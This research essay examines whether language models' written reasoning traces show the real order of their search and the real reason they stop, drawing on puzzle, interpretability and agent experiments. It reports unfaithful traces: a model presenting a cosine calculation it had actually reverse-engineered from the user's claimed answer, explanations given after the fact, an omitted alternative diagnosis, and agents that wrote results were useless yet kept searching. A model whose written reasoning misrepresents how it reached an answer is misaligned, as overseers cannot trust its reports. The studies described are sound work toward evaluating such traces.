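| Search | Days listed Monday to Wednesday | Days listed Wednesday to Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Name order | Ann Monday, Ben Wednesday, Cara Tuesday | Ann Wednesday, Ben Tuesday, Cara Monday |
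| Fewest possibilities first | Ann Tuesday, Ben Wednesday, Cara Monday | Ann Wednesday, Ben Monday, Cara Tuesday |

In the first column, the name-order search puts Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, finds no day left for Cara, and moves Ben to Wednesday. The other search starts with Cara because she has only two possible days, and never reaches a dead end.

Earlier answers had suggested that the models behave like the second kind of searcher, so Hou and Tang tested this on 48 new puzzles, each in four versions, and recorded every prediction before running the models. The table covers the versions for which the two kinds of search would give different answers, about 150 of the 192. Invalid answers count as matching neither.

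| Model | Answers that match fewest possibilities first | Answers that match name order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 11% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 48% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42% | 16% |

The differences were 37, 36 and 26 percentage points, and 40 points for gpt-oss-120b. The rule also identified the model's most common answer in 63 to 69 per cent of the 192 versions, compared with 21 per cent for a random guess, although Hou and Tang added this check after seeing the results.

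More than half of the answers still did not match the prediction. Many of these were near misses, since a model that did not give the first solution on the predicted path gave the second more often than chance would predict. On puzzles with six solutions, the second made up 29 to 40 per cent of the remaining valid answers, depending on the model, compared with 20 per cent for an even spread. Hou and Tang also fitted a mixture of eight search procedures and random choice to each model's answers. Random choice had a weight of 28 per cent for Olmo and almost half for the other two models, and name order had a weight of zero in all three.

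### Changing the order

Accurate predictions alone would not show that order matters, because someone who always searches in the same order makes the same choices as someone with fixed preferences, as Rubinstein and Salant's ranking illustrates. But if the models simply preferred certain solutions, changing the order in which the puzzle states the values should not change their answers.

Hou and Tang replaced the labels V1 to V5 with arbitrary words, so that the models could not rely on a familiar numerical order, and then reversed the order in which the prompt introduced them. This raised the share of answers that gave the newly predicted solution by 38 to 42 percentage points. Reversing the order in which the facts about each entity mentioned the values changed that share by only 4 to 7 points. We would expect this from the search described above, which tries the values one at a time but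 has to check every fact, wherever it appears. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, reversing the order of the stated values shifted answers by 33 to 41 points.

The models' answers also changed when they were told how to search. Hou and Tang gave them an order for the entities, an order for each entity's values, or both, and told them to keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. They chose orders that led to a different solution from either of the two natural searches. With both orders specified, the share of answers giving that solution rose by 39 to 72 percentage points, and by 27 to 54 points on ZebraLogic.

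A mistake in the first ZebraLogic runs provided some further evidence. The instruction to start at house 1 instead read "from House 3" or "from House 4", depending on the number of houses, which could be taken to mean starting at the last house. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of answers that matched a search from the last house rose from 47.9 to 60.7 per cent, while the share matching the intended search hardly changed. With the correct wording, 77 per cent of its answers matched the intended search.

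If a model reports the first solution it finds, mixing up the order should also produce more varied answers. Hou and Tang measured variety as breadth. For a puzzle with $B$ solutions, where $q(w)$ is the share of valid answers that give solution $w$,

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{B \sum_w q(w)^2}$$

Breadth is 100 per cent if a model's answers are spread evenly over all the solutions, and 17 per cent if it always gives the same one of six. When Hou and Tang relabelled the values and shuffled the facts at random for every request, breadth on the main puzzles rose by 28 to 39 points across the four models. On puzzles with six solutions, Qwen3-1.7B's breadth rose from 41 to 77 per cent. Asking the models to choose a valid solution uniformly at random changed breadth by at most 2 points. A model that ignored this request and searched in its usual way would arrive at its usual answer.

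Before the runs, Hou and Tang used their fitted mixture to forecast the gains from random presentation. For the six-solution puzzles, the forecasts for the three main models were 34, 45 and 32 points, and the actual gains were 36, 45 and 36. On ZebraLogic, breadth was 12 to 15 points lower than forecast, so something other than the order of presentation must also contribute to the defaults there.

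### A rule for answers, not for computation

Hou and Tang call their rule "MRV-like" to signal that the models' answers resemble those of a program using minimum remaining values (MRV), a method that constraint-solving programs have used for decades. They state repeatedly that the rule predicts which solution a model reports and does not describe how the model finds it.

Their data are consistent with several other processes. Because each fact removes one possible value, the entity with the fewest possibilities is also the one that the prompt mentions most often. A model that started with the most-mentioned entity would give the same answers without counting anything. A network could also reach the same solution without search, by scoring many combinations at once with a bias towards early values for the most restricted entities. On 41 of the 48 unmodified ZebraLogic puzzles, three different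 search procedures lead to the same solution, so defaults there barely distinguish between them.

In the order experiments, the preferred solution changed with the order, so a fixed preference for particular solutions cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments do not show that a model examines the values one after another, since order could equally influence a comparison made all at once. Order also affected the agents' choices in the shopping study by Cherep and colleagues, although the agents had looked at both products before choosing.

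### The first trial in the trace

To study the process more directly, Hou and Tang examined the traces themselves. When solving a puzzle, a model can usually make some deductions, such as filling in the only value an entity can take, before it has to guess. Hou and Tang marked the first point in each trace where the model tried out a value instead of deducing it, as in "Suppose E4 = V2". A language model helped with this coding, and one of the researchers checked a fifth of it.

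In 18 of 23 Olmo responses, 13 of 24 from Qwen3-1.7B and 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b, the first written trial was the one that the model's best-fitting search procedure would make. A random first trial would match much less often. The example puzzle that Hou and Tang print, one of the simplest, leaves eight open pairings of entity and value, so a random trial would match about one time in eight. For Olmo, the order in the text agrees fairly well with the order that its answers suggest. For gpt-oss-20b, the two disagree in more than half of the traces, so either the text or the fitted procedure gives the wrong order there.

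They also resampled the reasoning traces of 24 responses per model. They cut each trace after every tenth of its length, generated 16 continuations from each cut, and recorded the share that ended at the same solution as the original. The table shows how far through the reasoning this share typically first reached 90 per cent.

| Model | Four solutions | Six solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% |
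| Olmo-3.1-32B | 50% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 80% |

So the choice of solution was not fixed at the start. In a depth-first search, the first trial matters a great deal because the searcher abandons it only at a dead end. We should therefore expect the share to jump when the first trial appears in the trace. The share rose by 44 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 18 for Olmo and 11 for gpt-oss-20b between the cut before the trial and the cut after it.

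The jump is convincing for Qwen3-1.7B but not for gpt-oss-20b. The share can rise by at most 100 points over a whole trace, so the average rise per tenth of the trace is at most 10 points. The 11-point rise for gpt-oss-20b barely exceeds that, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 22. The text between two cuts also includes sentences outside the trial, which may have caused part of any rise.

Another test uses the length of the reasoning, since a model that writes out its search should write more when it runs into more dead ends. Hou and Tang counted the dead ends that the best-fitting procedure would reach on each puzzle and compared this count with the length of 31,589 traces that ended at the predicted solution. Each extra dead end went with about 2.3 per cent more text for Olmo and 2.4 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, or roughly one sentence in a 1,000-token trace. For Qwen3-1.7B there was no clear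 relationship.

The support for the rule is weak. The number of dead ends in a name-order search was not associated with length, which favours the rule, but the two counts predicted length almost equally badly. In pairs of puzzles that differed only in their value labels, the relationship was detectable in only one of six comparisons. Hou and Tang describe all three analyses of the traces as exploratory.

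### Answers without written reasoning

If the search takes place in the text, a model that cannot write out its reasoning should lose both its accuracy and its characteristic search order. This appeared to happen when Hou and Tang made the models answer immediately. The share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 points, and the preference for the rule's solution over the name-order solution fell by 49 points for Olmo, 50 for gpt-oss-20b and 98 for gpt-oss-120b. For Qwen3-1.7B, only six puzzles gave enough valid answers, which is too few to estimate the change in preference.

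The comparison changes too many things at once to settle the matter. Hou and Tang wrote the opening of the answer, which asked for the value of E1, so the model had to commit to E1 first, as a name-order search would. If gpt-oss-120b had started from roughly the 40-point preference it showed in the main test, a 98-point fall would mean it now heavily favoured the name-order solution, as this opening would encourage. The models were also limited to 48 tokens, and the few puzzles on which they still gave valid answers may differ from the rest.

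The drop in valid answers is easier to interpret, although the short limit and the unfamiliar format may explain part of it. It fits Korbak and his co-authors' argument that a model has to carry out a long calculation partly in its text. Hou and Tang's puzzles need several dependent steps, and their solutions, unlike the suppliers, do not exist until the solver constructs them.

### Considering without writing

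A few research groups have looked inside models for options and steps that do not appear in the text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret because they often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "rabbit" or "the sum ends in 5". They traced which features contributed to a given word, then suppressed or added the same features in the original model to see whether its behaviour changed as expected.

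In one test, the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

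"Habit" appears nowhere in the original couplet, so at least one option was active without the model writing it. The word order is also a misleading guide to the planning order, because the model had a candidate for the last word before it chose the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan ahead, or the method may miss some of its plans.

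A medical example is closer to a choice between listed options. The model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Before the answer, features for both pre-eclampsia and disorders of the gall bladder and bile ducts were active. Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features led the model to suggest asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gall bladder or bile duct disorder.

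The model's rationale for its original answer mentions pre-eclampsia but not the bile disorder. A reader who treated this text as search data would record one diagnosis, though the model had represented at least two. The features for the bile disorder were active before anyone intervened. This is stronger evidence than the changed answer alone, since removing the leading option could have sent the model looking for another.

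Lindsey and colleagues also found a trace that reverses the order of the calculation. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. Its text gives the cosine as about 0.8 and then multiplies by 5, but the network got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the text changed to match it. When the problem involved the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it did the calculation it described.

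Some steps happen at the same time, so they have no order to report. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum and worked out its last digit on separate, parallel paths, then combined the results into 95. When asked how it had done this, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model gave this explanation afterwards, as the stocking shoppers did, so it is not a trace. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a sequence of sentences corresponds to a sequence of computations.

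Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are selective. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The cases show that a model can plan ahead, work backwards and hold an unwritten alternative, but not how often it does so. They concern short outputs from a model Anthropic released in 2024, and none involves a long comparison of options.

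### Reading unwritten words

More recent work gives a broader picture of what a model can hold in its activations while its text is about something else. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, the method that picked up unwritten words about exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma games. It is based on how a small change to the activations at one point would affect what the model writes then and later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the method computes the average effect on the final layer:

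$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over a thousand texts, all positions $t$ in them, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point, even if it never writes them in this text.

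Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting. The model wrote only that sentence, but "orange" was the top reading in several of its layers. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared in the readings.

The researchers also checked whether the model used the concepts that appeared in the lens readings. Completing the phrase "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider, a word the phrase does not contain. "Spider" appeared in the readings, and when they swapped it for "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps redirected Sonnet 4.5's answers on 70 per cent of 50 such questions.

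Unwritten steps can still come in a definite order. Claude Opus 4.5 answered $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$ with 49 and wrote no working. In the readings at a single token, 21 ranked highest first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only in the last few. The model thus completed a sequential calculation between one word and the next. A search could therefore also be sequential without appearing in the text, at least if it is as short as this calculation, so unwritten options were not necessarily considered all at once.

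The words that appear in the lens readings may not be a reliable list of the options a model has considered. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read 80 words separated by commas and looked at the readings after each one. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the readings within the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. The model was presumably representing the category, so a word's presence did not mean the model had considered that item. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any one comma, and only one or two in any single layer.

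If a model holds so few unrelated items in this form, it may not be able to compare many dissimilar suppliers at once without writing something down. But the readings cover only part of what the activations contain, and the lens can miss any concept that takes more than one token to write, as supplier names often do. A supplier's absence from the readings is therefore no better evidence that the model didn't consider it than its absence from the written trace.

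Gurnee and colleagues also have evidence in favour of the written record. They removed the strongest readings from Sonnet 4.5's activations and tested it on school mathematics problems. This hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They infer that writing replaces some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, a trace that works through long calculations should contain more of the process than a trace about options the model can compare without writing out the comparison.

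Anthropic conducted the study on its own models, with some outside scrutiny before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions.

### A model that compares options without words

Researchers can watch a model's choice develop even when there is no text. Most language models pass each token through their layers once, but a few run it through the same layers repeatedly before they produce a word. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one of these, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so it can answer after any of them. Cui and Ye gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded the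 probability it assigned to each of the four options after each of 30 repetitions.

These records resemble answer trajectories, but obtaining them doesn't require cutting off a sentence. At first the probability was spread over the four options. One option then became the most probable, often a wrong answer closely related to the wording of the question, and the model either stayed with it or switched to another. When asked how biologists classify starfish, for example, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

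Cui and Ye counted a change of mind when one option led for at least three repetitions, and a different one later led for at least three and was the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases, and the new answer was correct in 52 per cent of them. In 72 per cent, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar to the question. They compare this with a chance level of 25 per cent, but their figures cover only the three wrong answers, so a third would be a fairer baseline, though 72 per cent is well above both.

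They also replaced the wrong answers with obviously unrelated ones, and the model's probabilities settled sooner. According to the abstract, this cut the time spent exploring by 54 per cent, but according to the text, the harder questions took 54 per cent more steps, which means the easier ones took about 35 per cent fewer.

On this evidence, the model does not seem to consider the options one at a time, as it would under Simon's rule. All four have some probability from the beginning, and the model revises its comparison of them. But the initial spread may be partly an artefact, because Cui and Ye showed each question with its options in 25 random orders and averaged the results. A model that always began by strongly favouring whichever option came first would look undecided after this averaging. Averaging is the right way to remove an effect of position, but someone studying search order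 would want to know about that effect.

Huginn is small and unusual, and the questions in the study have right answers. Cui and Ye suggest that a written chain of thought may be a partial account of a search like Huginn's. They did not test any model that writes its reasoning, so their study shows only that a network can consider several options, settle on one and then switch to another without writing any of this down.

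### What a trace can establish about order

The best-supported claim about order is that a model's choices change when a researcher reorders the options in the prompt or tells the model what order to use. This claim doesn't depend on reading traces. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, the change was tens of percentage points.

The trace reliably shows which options the model wrote about and in what order. We can reasonably treat the written order as an approximate search order when the task is too long for the model to do without writing and the text agrees with a prediction made in advance, as Olmo's first trials mostly did. Without such a check, the written order may only be the order of the explanation, as it was for the cosine.

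The model could have represented E and F without writing about either, as it did with the alternative diagnosis, so their absence from the trace does not show that it never considered them. Hint experiments have shown that a trace can omit something that changed the answer.

The researcher can test whether E had any influence. She keeps the first four sentences of the trace, which end with "C comes to 74, and that would do". She then changes the description of supplier E in the question, making E worth 30 in one version and 88 in the other, and forces an answer in each. If the model chooses C equally often in both, E's value was probably not affecting the choice at that point. If it chooses C much more often when E is worth 30, the model can take E into account although its text has not mentioned E. The request for an answer may itself have prompted the comparison, so a difference is harder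 to interpret than no difference. She can reduce this doubt by letting the model continue from the same sentence and checking whether E's value affects the final choice even in continuations that never mention E.

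## Whether the written reason for stopping is what stops the search

The supplier trace ends with "At 74, C is good enough." Even if the trace lists the options in the order the model considered them and C is worth 74, the model may have stopped for a different reason.

### Three tests of a stopping reason

If the judgement that an option is good enough controls the search, a researcher should find that:

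- The chance of stopping jumps once the best option found passes the level the model has stated.
- The chance of stopping does not depend on how many options remain.
- The chance of stopping moves when she alters the judgement and holds everything else fixed.

Stopping here means evaluating no new options, since the written commitment and the end of the text can come at different points. The jump in the probability of stopping need not be sharp, and Caplin and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated people's reservation levels.

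To look for the jump, the researcher needs a level that the model stated before it reached the option. "C is good enough" contains no number, and a model could write it about any option it had decided to take. If the trace opens with "Anything worth 70 or more will do," she can keep that sentence and the evaluations of A and B, change the question so that C is worth 66, 69, 71 or 78, and generate 100 continuations from each version. If the stated level controls stopping, few continuations should stop after C at 69 and most should stop at 71. If the share that stop rises smoothly from 66 to 78, the model is responding to C's value but not to the level it wrote.

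C always has to be the third option considered, because in an ordinary collection of traces the best option found so far improves as the search goes on. A model that always stopped after four options would therefore seem to stop more often when it had found something good.

The second test follows from Dean's equation for the optimal level, which does not include the number of options left. The researcher could list one, three or ten more ordinary suppliers after C and compare how often the model stops at C. A difference would show that something besides the written level affects stopping, but the model might still have a level. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) notes that when a chooser does not know the distribution, what she learns during the search can make a simple cutoff suboptimal. A longer list may also lead a model to expect better options. In people,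 estimated levels rose with menu size.

The researcher can change only the judgement by leaving C at 74 and replacing "that would do" with "that falls short". If many more continuations then go on to D, the written judgement affects stopping. She also needs a version with a neutral rewording, because any edit may disturb the model. If the new judgement makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because sentences that a model did not write itself had little effect in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues. The model may also hold its judgement of C in its activations, where editing the text might not change it.

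Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered a model's activations to test whether its confidence affects its decision to answer a question or abstain. Four models, including GPT-4o, first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They abstained more often on questions where they had been less confident the first time. The researchers used this relationship to estimate the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain, the counterpart of a reservation level. Steering Google's Gemma 3 27B to be more confident made it abstain less, and steering it to be less confident made it abstain more. All four models' stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after accounting for the probabilities of their answers.

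This is some of the best evidence that a judgement can control whether a model commits. But the researchers built the steering direction from questions on which Gemma preferred its best answer to abstaining, some by a wide margin and some by a narrow one, so adding it may push the model towards or away from the abstain option directly, without changing how good the answer seems. The models also answered immediately, so there was no search to stop.

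*The Halt Vector* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that shortens the model's text, with a correlation of −0.82 between steering and length. Steering along this direction changes how readily the model stops, but it can't show whether a judgement about an option normally makes the model stop. To test a stopping reason, a researcher has to change the judgement rather than the readiness to stop.

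### Agents that judge results useless and search on

The gap between judgement and stopping is easier to measure in agents (language models that work in steps and use tools such as a search engine) because each search is a separate action. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and allowed at most eight actions per question. The researchers could make the search tool fail by having it return paragraphs from a different question. In some runs it failed throughout, and in others it recovered after one to three failures or began to fail at the third result.

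After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so the question could not affect its search. When the tool failed throughout, every agent whose judgements they recorded called the results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, yet most kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, but voluntarily answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

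Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step because long runs of useless results also come late, so simply counting the stops that follow them would be misleading. Suppose an agent has seen four results. In one history it judged all four useless, and in the other it judged only the second useful. The contrast $\Delta$ is the probability that it answers after the first kind of history minus the probability that it answers after the second. $\Delta$ is positive if the agent stops because useless results have piled up, and zero if its stopping depends only on the number of steps taken.

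| Model | Answered after five useless results | $\Delta$, no help | $\Delta$, rule stated in the prompt | $\Delta$, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | −0.11 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | −0.06 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | −0.07 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

The stated rule told agents to stop searching and answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. To enforce it, once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software around it blocked every action except answering. This design produces the positive figures in the last column, which show roughly how large $\Delta$ would be if the judgements controlled stopping. When the rule was only stated, $\Delta$ for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B was about a quarter as large. Even this effect is doubtful for Qwen3-32B, because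 it shrank to +0.02 when the researchers compared histories within the same question.

A negative $\Delta$ can be sensible, because an agent that has already found something useful has more reason to answer. The researchers used a second model to separate this effect from that of useless results. Without help, each further judgement that a result was useless lowered the three smaller agents' chance of answering by 0.01 to 0.02. Under the enforced rule, each one raised it by 0.15 to 0.17.

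Agents might also keep searching because nobody has told them that searches are limited. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong, the three smaller agents did answer, but 51 to 79 per cent of their answers on a failing source came at the last allowed action. When the researchers doubled the limit, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Stopping therefore depended on how many actions remained, which we would not expect if the agents followed a rule based on the evidence.

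More reasoning did not fix this. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97 per cent of the questions where the tool always failed, up from 11 per cent with it off. But it also answered before seeing any real result on 47 per cent of the questions where the tool recovered after two failures, and its $\Delta$ was +0.01. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly followed the evidence when deciding on its own to stop, and it still used up its budget on 45 per cent of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

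The results apply directly to reading traces because the agents also wrote these judgements in their own reasoning. The written judgements matched those from the copied conversations at 87 to 96 per cent of decision points. After writing five times in a row that a result was useless, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each stopped searching and answered on only one question out of more than 260.

However, Zhang and colleagues studied agents that judged a source "useless", not agents that judged an option "good enough". Giving up on a bad source is closer to what a satisficer does when nothing meets her standard than to accepting supplier C. The unaided agents had also never said they would stop after five failures, so only the stated-rule condition compares an agent's behaviour with a rule it had been given. The experiment is still a warning for anyone reading traces, because a model can repeat an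 accurate judgement many times without acting on it.

### Searching too long and stopping too soon

Agents also keep searching after they have found what they need. *KARL* (2026), a report by Databricks AI Research, describes an agent made by training an existing model, GLM 4.5 Air, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. One of the agent's tasks is to search about 100,000 documents for the single person or thing that meets several conditions. On 87 questions, the original model and two successive versions of KARL all retrieved every document they needed in both of two attempts.

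| Model | Average searches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91 | 53% |
| KARL, first round of training | 52 | 64% |
| KARL, second round of training | 32 | 71% |

All three did most of their searching after they had retrieved the last necessary document. They may not have accepted an answer before carrying on, because a model can retrieve a document without recognising that it settles the question. The searches after retrieval were also especially numerous in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. To tell whether a model kept searching after it had recognised a good option, a researcher would need the model's own judgement at each step as well as a list of the documents it had seen.

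Individual cases are more informative. In one, KARL identified the correct answer at step 7 and then ran more than ten further searches. The report says some of these extra searches check that the candidate meets every condition, while others come after it has met them all, apparently to increase the model's confidence. In another case, the question had five conditions and KARL answered even though it could not verify the last, after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another. The report concludes that training did not produce a fixed stopping rule. The difference in length is weak evidence for that, because a satisficer with a fixed level also stops earlier when she happens to find a good option earlier. Stopping with one condition unverified is better evidence, at least against a rule that requires all five to be verified.

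Models also stop too soon. On a question that needed arithmetic with sports statistics, KARL gave up after 13 searches, although it had already retrieved the figures it needed. On another question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after 25 steps and concluded that the information was unavailable, but KARL found it at step 155. Sonnet's conclusion was false but may still have been why it stopped, so checking whether a stated reason is true does not show whether it caused the model to stop.

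In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both errors, unnecessary searches and missed ones, in two search agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1. For each step with a search, they asked the model to answer that step's question from its own knowledge and the text so far. If it could, they counted the search as unnecessary. For each step without a search, they checked whether the information the model wrote was correct, and treated mistakes as signs that it should have searched.

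| Agent | Searches it did not need | Errors in steps without a search |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34.0% |

The same agent can therefore search too much at some steps and too little at others, which an average number of searches per question would hide. But the measures compare each step with what the model needed, not with its own estimate of what it needed. A model may search unnecessarily because it underestimated its ability to answer, and an error in a step without a search may be a reasoning mistake that no search would have prevented. Neither measure identifies why the model stopped, although combining this procedure with the judgements that Zhang and colleagues recorded would come closer.

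Other results suggest that agents stop because of features their traces may not mention. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study, CaRT, in which models relied on superficial signs such as the number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact. In *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026), DeepSeek V4 had received the same documents in every run but on different schedules, and the schedule changed how often it opted to search again by up to 14.7 percentage points. The schedule may have had this effect by changing the notes the model made and the evidence it gathered along the way.

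### Verification or another stopping rule

When a model writes that option C is good enough and then evaluates D, it may have already settled on C and be checking its choice. Or it may be using a different stopping rule from the one it wrote, such as searching until it reaches the end of the list, finds an option that meets a higher standard, or has considered its usual number of options.

As with the text after a last switch, much of the evidence fits both explanations. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) classifies 61 to 93 per cent of the steps in mathematical reasoning as redundant, across four models and two sets of problems. It also proves that if training rewards only correct answers and ignores length, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. A model trained this way has no incentive to stop when an answer is good enough, but it could continue by checking that answer or by considering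 another option. The training penalises neither, so the proof does not favour either explanation. In *SyncThink* (2026), accuracy levelled off after about 60 per cent of the reasoning, while the marker that ends the reasoning still ranked around 1,000th among the words the model might write next. A model that had settled on an answer but was still going to check it would show the same delay.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is clearer, because an agent that has found nothing useful has no candidate to verify, so verification can't explain why it keeps searching. The effect of doubling the budget suggests that the agent is working to a deadline. It is then plausible that agents that have found a good option also work to a deadline, though having a candidate may change how they behave.

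The case for verification would be stronger with independent evidence that the model had settled. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) looked for this evidence in activations. It ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and measured how similar the activations were across runs at the fourth step. On questions where activations were more similar, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). However, runs that had read similar documents also had similar activations, and the correlation disappeared after controlling for the full text the agent had read. It was also absent on hard questions. Similarity scores for questions the model usually got right overlapped with scores for those it consistently got wrong, so the measure could not show when the model had settled too early.

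Mehta and Datta also added an instruction at the third step to commit to one reasoning strategy. Run length then varied 28 per cent less than when they added neutral text of the same length. The reduction relative to an agent that received no added text was not statistically significant after correction, and accuracy did not improve. The measure compares several runs, so it can't show when a single run settled.

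A researcher could separate the explanations by changing what the model finds after it accepts an option. For example, the six suppliers are worth 52, 61, 74, 58, 88 and 72, and the model has just written that C, at 74, is good enough. The table gives the predictions for four ways of continuing the trace from there.

| What the model is doing | Choice if D is worth 90 instead of 58 | Last new option on the original list | Effect of adding ten suppliers at the end |
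|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying C, having settled on it | C | Any | None |
| Searching to the end of the list | D | F | Longer search |
| Searching for an option worth at least 80 | D | E | None |
| Examining four options | D | D | None |

The researcher would make each change in the question and resample the trace from the point where the model accepts C. A change to D may still affect the model before it evaluates D in the text. Agents avoid this problem because they cannot see a result until they search for it. The researcher can let an agent name a candidate that meets its stated standard, then control whether the next search returns a better candidate, a worse one or evidence against the current one. If the agent keeps its candidate when a better one appears but drops it after learning of a fault, it was verifying. An agent that switches to the better candidate was still choosing, even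 if it had written that the first one was good enough.
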